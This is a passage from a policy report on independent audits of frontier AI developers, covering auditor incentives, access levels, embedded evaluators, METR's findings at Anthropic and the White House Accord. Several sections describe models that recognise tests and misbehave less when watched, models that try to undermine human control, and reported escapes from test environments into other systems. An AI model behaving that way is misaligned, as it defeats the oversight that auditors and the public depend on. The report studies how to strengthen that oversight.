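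Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Honest audits probably had the most effect on the worst polluters because their owners had more reason to fear the regulator's response. The regulator rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings above ten times the limit.

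Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms only as a package, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and a recent backcheck seemed to make auditors more careful at ordinary plants too. These are only hints, because the comparisons were not randomised. The parts also probably depend on each other. An auditor who faced no backchecks could take the higher fee and still report inaccurately, and if auditors were not assigned at random, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. A government that copied only the backchecks therefore could not count on an 80% reduction.

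The researchers tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They warn that results could fade after two years, for instance if backcheckers began to collude with auditors.

### Would the Gujarat reforms work for AI?

They should transfer best to AI apps and agent skills. A second tester can give the same version of an app the same prompts a week later, much as the engineers in Gujarat resampled the same chimney. There are also enough products to assign at random to a few dozen testing firms. An app store could try this without waiting for a law.

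Assigning auditors at random would be harder for the largest AI developers. Forty-two audit firms worked in the first year of the Gujarat experiment, but only a few organisations have the expertise to examine a frontier developer, and they specialise. Brundage and colleagues note that Apollo Research concentrates on deception by AI models and SecureBio on biological risks, so a random draw might send the wrong experts. A public body could still choose from a short list of suitable auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as auditors of frontier developers certainly would.

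A judgement is also harder to backcheck than a chemical reading. Two competent auditors could interview the same safety team and disagree about whether managers listen to it. Paying them for agreement would encourage each to guess what the other will say. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. For AI, the overseer could have the developer plant a known flaw in a test model or a set of records. That would measure whether the auditor looks carefully, even when the larger question has no single right answer.

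In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants studied. No AI regulator has a comparable record of penalties, so similar reforms might make audit reports more honest without changing how developers behave.

### TRUSTe and adverse selection

Companies can usually decide whether to seek a certificate. If the checks are weak, the companies with the most to hide may be the most eager to apply. Economists call this adverse selection, and it also affects insurance, where people who expect to need a payout are the most eager to buy a policy. A certificate is informative only if trustworthy companies are more likely to get it than untrustworthy ones.

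Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on TRUSTe, which sold the best-known privacy seal on the early web. He compared its list of certified sites with data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to each site with a single-use email address to see how much spam followed, and installed any programs the site offered to look for spyware.

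Among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of those without it. For a shopper who knew nothing else about a site, the seal was therefore a reason to trust it slightly less. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address.

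Judging sites by their later conduct, Edelman found that none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. The respectable early members seem to have given the seal a good reputation, which dubious companies could then benefit from by buying the seal.

The rival seal BBBOnLine suggests that fees were not the whole explanation. It charged websites up to $7,000 a year, close to TRUSTe's top fee of $7,999, but examined applicants more thoroughly. Only three of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in the sample were untrustworthy, but 287 sites are too few to show that its sites were better than average. BBBOnLine approved sites slowly and had issued just 631 certificates, while the more lenient TRUSTe did much more business. BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

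TRUSTe (2006) had rejected an early version of these findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every certified site had to change something first. It argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. Of four companies that Edelman had criticised by name, two had left the programme and a third had been on the membership list by mistake.

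In reply, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* pointed out that one of the departed companies had held the seal for more than 13 months, and that the mistaken listing had lasted at least 17 months. Edelman also disclosed in it that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe had a point about scope, because a site can send someone hundreds of emails a week without breaking its own privacy policy, but few shoppers would have guessed that a site with a seal of trust could do this.

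In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified site each year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 per missed check. In the formula, p had been low for years and L turned out to be small.

California's voluntary scheme for AI could attract the wrong applicants in the same way. The state could find out by comparing the safety records of verified and unverified systems, as Edelman did for websites. Compulsory audits avoid adverse selection because every large developer needs one, but they don't stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor.

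### Who pays AI evaluators now

AI companies still do most of the checking of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and found that 68% were internal. Some of the outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Other funding came mostly from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose.

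METR relies on donations and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it makes significant use of free access to their models. Its head, Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company.

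In January 2026, Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public mission, and raised money from venture investors. Apollo Research (2026) says it made the change because demand for its work was growing faster than a nonprofit could meet. It is building software to monitor AI coding agents and will first offer it to companies at the forefront of making or using such agents. It still evaluates frontier developers' models, and says it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025.

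A developer could therefore buy Apollo's software while Apollo is judging that developer's models. Andersen had the same problem, on a far larger scale, with its Enron consulting contracts. Apollo has set up a separate product team and reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. These safeguards could help if investors press for leniency, but they would do less if a large customer hinted that it might cancel its contract.

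Companies generally pay the commercial assessors that audit them. Certification bodies bill the companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and leading AI developers hire conventional security auditors on similar terms.

Philanthropy frees evaluators from that pressure but leaves many of them dependent on the same donors. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded several of them. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of about $2.2 million to Apollo. The foundation was also a principal backer when FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, raised more than $30 million, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). *Support Us*, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, lists a $22.7 million gift from the foundation in October 2026 alone. A change of priorities at one foundation could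 hurt several evaluators at once.

Donors can have a stake in the companies too. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. All three finance foundations or funds that support AI evaluators. This doesn't mean they influence the findings, but readers of a report on Anthropic should be able to find out whether the evaluator's main donors still own part of the company.

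Individual experts may have more at stake than their employers. People often move between AI companies and evaluators, and some keep their shares. Suppose an auditor earns $300,000 a year and holds $3 million of stock in a former employer. If a critical report cut the share price by 5%, the auditor would lose $150,000, or half a year's pay. An auditor with shares in a competitor would instead be tempted to be too critical. Selling the shares would remove the conflict, but stock in a private company can be hard to sell, and excluding everyone who owns some would rule out many of the people who know these systems best. At a minimum, nobody should assess a company whose shares they hold. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction.

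Disclosure also has to be prompt. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems. The next month Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of the benchmark.

### When access takes the place of a fee

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to see anything the public can't. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid harsh findings to keep their access to future models. In the formula, continued access is part of G. It may be worth more than a fee to a nonprofit, whose donors are paying for work that requires access.

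METR has shown that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still criticize it. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model, with a small sample and insufficiently detailed questions.

This is good evidence about METR but weaker evidence about evaluators in general. METR is well known and well funded, so a developer that shut it out would face awkward questions. A small firm with one large client has no such protection, and if it softens a report, outsiders will probably never know. Compulsory audits would help because a developer could no longer avoid scrutiny altogether by refusing access, though it could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

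### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay, including insurers, industry levies, pools run by regulators, and business customers. They recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence. All four would work better if the audited company also lost the power to choose its auditor. A levy, for example, still takes money from AI companies, but a company that can't pick the auditor or withhold the fee has much less influence over the report.

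*Insurers* pay when something goes wrong, so they want to know how likely that is. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s for this reason, when new electrical wiring was causing fires. Insurers can estimate the risk of fire from past fires, but catastrophic AI failures are too rare for that. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. If a policy pays out at most $100 million and a failure does $10 billion of harm, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. Insurers will therefore probably be good at demanding checks on frequent, moderate harms, such as bad advice from a medical chatbot, but less interested in the disasters that worry governments most.

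Insurers can also refuse to cover AI risks rather than pay someone to examine them, and some have asked regulators for permission to refuse. Insurers that do cover these risks compete for customers, so a developer could shop for a lenient insurer instead of a lenient auditor.

*Levies* could raise a lot of money at a low rate. A 0.05% charge on annual revenue of $20 billion, for example, would bring in $10 million. Public companies already pay a levy to fund the US board that inspects financial auditors, but it doesn't fund the audits themselves. The main danger is that an industry body would spend the money and appoint the auditors, which would let developers collectively regain their influence. Because there are so few frontier developers, the largest might supply most of the budget and could threaten to lobby for a lower rate.

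*Regulator-run pools* have the best evidence behind them, because Gujarat's central pool worked. However, the researchers, not the regulator, assigned the auditors and raised the money. A state agency would face pressure that the researchers did not, from companies that want a friendlier auditor and from politicians who want those companies to invest locally. Governments also buy AI systems and sometimes quarrel with the companies that make them, so a ministry could want a report that is too kind or too harsh. Assigning auditors at random from a published list would limit the effect of these pressures, if the list were long enough.

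*Buyers* such as hospitals and banks suffer when a product fails, so they have good reason to want accurate audits. The comparison of credit rating agencies gives some support to charging the people who rely on a report. But once a report is public, every other hospital can read it for free, so each has a reason to let someone else pay. Buyers could keep the report secret, but that would leave patients and the public no better informed. A buyer's concerns are also narrower than society's. A bank wants to know whether a model will misjudge loan applications, and has little reason to pay for research into whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen. Governments are an exception because they buy AI systems and are also responsible for public safety. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems.

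Illinois could reduce the conflict of interest before 2028 without new money. It could ban auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit, and require developers to explain publicly why they have dropped an auditor. It could also appoint each auditor for a fixed term that the developer can neither cut short nor renew. The state would have to choose the auditor itself. Gujarat limited auditors to three years at the same plant, but this made little difference because the plant chose the replacement.

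## What the auditor may see, and how long the finding holds

An auditor with no financial reason to be lenient can still clear a dangerous system if the developer withholds the records that matter. Even an accurate finding can go out of date within weeks, because developers keep changing their models.

### What each kind of access can establish

With *black-box access*, an auditor sends a model questions and reads the answers, much as a customer does. If the model writes working code for a cyberattack, the auditor has proved that it can, but a failure shows much less, because someone more skilled might have succeeded or a filter might have blocked an answer the model could give. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to let auditors switch off the filters. They also suggest testing "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards, to see what could happen if those safeguards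 failed.

*Grey-box access* adds a partial view of how the developer built and tested the model, such as samples of the training and testing logs. The auditor can then repeat some of the developer's tests and check whether it reported only the favorable results, but can't verify logs outside the sample.

*White-box access* lets the auditor see the model's weights and its internal calculations as it runs. The auditor can also alter the model, for example by training it further to check for hidden abilities. But an auditor with full access to one model learns nothing about other models the developer hasn't disclosed.

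An auditor can learn how the company makes decisions from its documents, logs and staff. The auditor may read in a checklist that the safety team approved a launch, then learn in an interview that the team had one evening to do it. Records of computing power can reveal a training run that no document mentions, but they are hard to keep accurately. The company produces most of this evidence itself, so the auditor has to compare one source with another.

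Auditors need more than one kind of access because a finding can be correct and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might clear a company's main chatbot while an internal research model has far broader permissions. Or the auditor might test a well-defended public service while the model's weights sit in poorly protected storage, where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards.

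Developers have good reason to control deep access because a leak could expose trade secrets or the model itself. Auditors need some privacy too, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to pass. *Position* (2025), a paper on this problem, examines cryptography and special hardware as ways to protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that no customer uses. For now, auditors mostly have to rely on older methods, such as working on the developer's premises or on laptops the developer monitors.

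### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ in what the auditor sees and how much the auditor must rely on the company's own claims.

| Level | Evidence | Can detect | Can miss | Who audits | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks of black-box tests on several versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | One evaluation organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 |
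| AAL-2 | Months of grey-box access, safety records, interviews across departments | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations, with specialists where needed | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years of white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware | Several accredited auditors that the developer doesn't pay | Several million dollars a year |
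| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

The paper's sample conclusions differ greatly by level. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm having reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its own release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could rule out any secret training run above an agreed size. At AAL-4, the auditor could confirm that the company had kept to limits on training for dangerous abilities, even if it had tried to cheat.

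If an auditor reports that it didn't get a system to help with cyberattacks, a minister can't conclude that the system is unable to. But an auditor who gets a system to write a working attack in the first week doesn't need two more years of access to be believed.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best anyone had achieved. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily.

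They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, but cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that Illinois will require to be audited. Qualified people and the developer's cooperation are harder to get.

Many of the paper's authors are prospective auditors, including staff of Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions. Its account of what each level can detect is also expert judgement. Nobody has measured how sensitive these audits are, the way Xiong and Zhang did for ClawHub's scanners.

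### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Access improved quickly after January. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating AI companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

Apollo Research wanted evaluators to go further and work inside the companies. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing the final version of a model, shortly before release, comes too late. It gave the example of a breach at the model-hosting company Hugging Face that arose from events much earlier in a model's development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside the company that made it, long before any customer used it.

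In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

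OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or human control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second project, on OpenAI's monitoring, is at an earlier stage.
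- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

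The two companies' terms differ most on scope and redaction.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | An agreed question for each assessor |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them | Assessors publish their findings, but Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
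| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it considers them justified | Apollo and Transluce may explain how they affected the conclusions |
| Delay | Anthropic can't block publication | OpenAI can request one |
| Ending | Ongoing, but voluntary for Anthropic | Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks |

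OpenAI's pilots give less access than Altman promised. NPR described the access as much more restrictive than "employee level" in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access.

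Transluce did get some useful protections. It can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. The two sides intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most worrying term, because those models may be OpenAI's most capable and the public has no other way to learn about them.

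On Brundage's scale, METR's new position at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. Apollo's pilot could approach that level for one type of risk. Transluce gets six weeks with tests that OpenAI has selected, which is nearer to AAL-1, although it will see more than most AAL-1 auditors would. None of the three reaches AAL-3, which would let the auditor examine anything it wanted.

Both companies also remain free to stop. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no before METR's new arrangement began, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. Gyges also cited METR's small staff and its employees' social ties with people at AI companies, which METR itself discloses. The objection about authority is the strongest. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.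 Expelling METR would bring a company some bad publicity, but the company could more quietly offer less access the next time.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR's first big assessment under deep access shows what an evaluator inside a company can learn and how little of it outsiders may see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

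Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got better access than it had expected, even though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's own measurements of their performance.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

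The access was most valuable when METR compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, it put its best estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

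Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR had also found problems earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. In its May review of a different risk report, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence Anthropic hadn't presented, including METR's own tests. An evaluator that can accept a company's conclusion while rejecting its argument is more useful than one that gives only a pass or a fail.

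According to METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and publish a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

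Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, and publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. But this reason explains less well why nobody else may see the evidence in confidence. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

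A second evaluator could check METR's reasoning under the same confidentiality rules, without anyone publishing the details. This kind of backcheck would take little work compared with the original assessment.

The October terms may also leave less room for redaction. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, whereas the terms it announced in October limit redaction to narrow categories. One of those categories, "model architecture", could still allow a lot of redaction if read broadly. METR's next reports will show how much difference the new terms make.

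### Can employees speak freely?

Interviews help an auditor only if employees feel able to be honest. A company must be able to discipline someone who leaks secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But employees who don't know exactly what they may share could tell evaluators as little as possible.

Under OpenAI's November agreements, the evaluator Apollo can't publish information from a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

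The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and a formal confirmation puts the company on record. But if an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a monitoring alarm, and Apollo can't find the alarm in the logs, OpenAI can keep the engineer's account out of the report. The rule gives the company the most control over claims that lack written evidence, as claims about cutting corners usually do.

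Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Employees also need to know that they won't lose their jobs for doing so. Companies could tell staff in writing which evaluators they may talk to and what they may share, and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to those rules. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that the highest levels of assurance include protected channels for whistleblowers.

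### Models that suspect a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. AI models can often guess when they are being audited, unlike the factory chimneys that auditors measured in Gujarat.

A low rate of misbehaviour is weak evidence of safety if the model detected that it was being tested. Apollo Research lists this problem among the three main limits of testing only a model's final version.

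Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it thinks the work is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of an auditor's tasks, the auditor will measure a rate of 5%. If the next version suspects a test in 90% of them, the measured rate will fall to 1%, and the developer could report a fivefold improvement even though the model behaves no better with customers.

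OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. It also found that reasoning about being tested increased during training meant to make its models more capable, so the problem could grow as models improve.

Deeper access gives auditors some ways to work around a model's ability to recognize tests. They can search records of the model's real work inside the company, which it is less likely to treat as a test. They can also compare versions from different stages of training, or look inside the model for signs that it is holding back. Apollo and METR plan to use some of these methods at OpenAI. The methods are promising but not foolproof, since a model that has learned to expect tests may treat real work as a test too. The problem is worst for black-box audits, which have little evidence beyond the model's behavior in tests.

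### When a finding expires

A finding describes a system as it was when the auditor examined it. The developer may later add a web browser, loosen a filter or send some users to a cheaper model, all under the same product name. Any of these changes can make an accurate finding misleading.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer makes one change a week and each has a 2% chance of invalidating an audit's conclusion. After six months, there is a 41% chance that the conclusion no longer holds, even if no single change seemed important enough to justify a new audit.

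Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any assumption stops being true. They recommend checking different parts of a company at different speeds.

*Periodic reviews* suit things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture. An auditor might examine these once or twice a year, and the finding should carry an expiry date so that people notice a missed review. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to be repeatable at intervals, independent of product launches, which also allows it to cover models that are never publicly released.

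*Triggers* are events that bring an auditor back before the next scheduled audit, such as a new training run, a release or a serious incident. A finding can also have a trigger built into its scope. Anthropic's February risk report, for example, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so its conclusion does not extend to a more capable one.

*Continuous monitoring* covers what can change from one day to the next. Software can send the model the same questions every day and alert the auditor if the answers change or if someone alters a filter. At AAL-2, the auditor also checks that customers are using the model it examined, by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs customers receive with those in the examined model's outputs.

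An audit of a hospital's triage assistant might expire after six months, or sooner if the supplier replaced the model, connected it to patients' records or reported a serious error. Until then, daily tests would check whether the assistant still sent patients with chest pain to emergency care.

The developer should not decide alone whether a change is big enough to reopen an audit, because it has an incentive to call every change minor. The auditor can avoid many arguments by specifying in advance which changes trigger a review. "Any new tool that can send messages" is much easier to apply than "any material change". The review needn't be a full audit. If a developer changes only its filter against cyberattacks, the auditor can retest that filter and leave the rest of its findings in place.

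Audit findings may need to expire sooner. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, nearly four months later. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, that delay covers as much progress as it used to make in almost eight months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If progress does accelerate further, an annual audit could describe models that the company had already replaced several times.

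## What follows when a company fails or refuses an audit

Even when an auditor examines the right things and reaches the right conclusion, someone else has to act on the finding for anything to change. The table lists the possible consequences from least to most forceful.

| Consequence | Who can impose it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The auditor | A right to publish |
| Lost customers or insurance | Buyers and insurers | Access to the report, and an alternative supplier or client |
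| Removal from a store | The platform operator | A rule that the product has broken |
| Loss of a legal benefit | A certifier that withdraws a certificate, or a court | A law that rewards certified companies |
| Fines | A regulator or court | A legal duty, and proof that the company broke it |
| A ban on release | A government, or the company's own board | Legal power over the product, or a board willing to overrule managers |

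These consequences are ordered by formal force rather than by how much they hurt the developer. Most developers would rather pay a $10,000 fine than lose a large bank as a customer. Even the strongest measures have gaps, since a ban on release doesn't affect a model the developer uses only internally.

An audit with none of these consequences only provides information. That information can still help a hospital choose between two suppliers, but a developer with eager customers can carry on as before.

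The penalties for refusing an audit should also be at least as severe as those for failing one. Otherwise companies that expect to fail will refuse, and auditors will mostly examine companies that expect to pass.

### The White House Accord

The main voluntary scheme in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The text, much of which appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, commits each company to four things:

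1. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and make sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

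Recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI prompted the clause about breaking into systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that all three had disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced some on 3 December, after a meeting with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

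| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

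The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor hired in December may therefore have no finished standard to audit against. The company may then be tempted to ask the auditor to help write one, which would leave the auditor judging its own work.

The accord doesn't penalize a company for missing a deadline or set deadlines for auditors to finish their work. It also doesn't settle who may stop a release. Suppose an auditor reports in March that a model's filters against biological weapons don't work, and the company plans to launch the model in April. The board committee is supposed to see that the company fixes the filters, but the accord doesn't require the company to delay the launch until they are fixed.

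On the day of the signing, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Months after those warnings, OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. A board committee with the power to act might have intervened if it had heard the warnings directly, which is probably the best argument for the fourth commitment.

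In defense of the accord, the administration argues that companies understand their models better than any outsider could. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump told reporters the models are very complex and hard for somebody else to "get into", and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expects law enforcement and intelligence agencies to catch people who misuse AI.

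The companies make a more modest case. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said they want to give customers confidence that the technology works as intended (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). He called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree on.

The accord has the advantage of speed. The six companies promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while the first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away and Congress is deadlocked. The accord also leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law.

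A public promise can have legal force too. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, as it did when TRUSTe skipped the yearly checks it had advertised. A company that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned would run a similar risk. But because such suits depend on a false claim, a company that openly admitted missing the deadline would probably face little risk of one.

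Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the text of the accord supports her objection.

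Even the people behind the accord disagree about what it achieved. Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start".

The accord may change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already use outside evaluators and may be able to count them as their auditors. It could matter more at companies that have given outsiders less access. Whether each company names its auditor and publishes the scope of the audit will be an early sign of how seriously it takes the accord.

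### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must have an independent private auditor check it every year for race and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the software.

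The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the software selects divided by the highest share it selects from any group. If it selects 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 75 of 500 women (15%), the impact ratio for women is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. American employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so no employer can fail the audit. An employer that has published a ratio of 0.75 can keep using the software unless another anti-discrimination law prohibits it.

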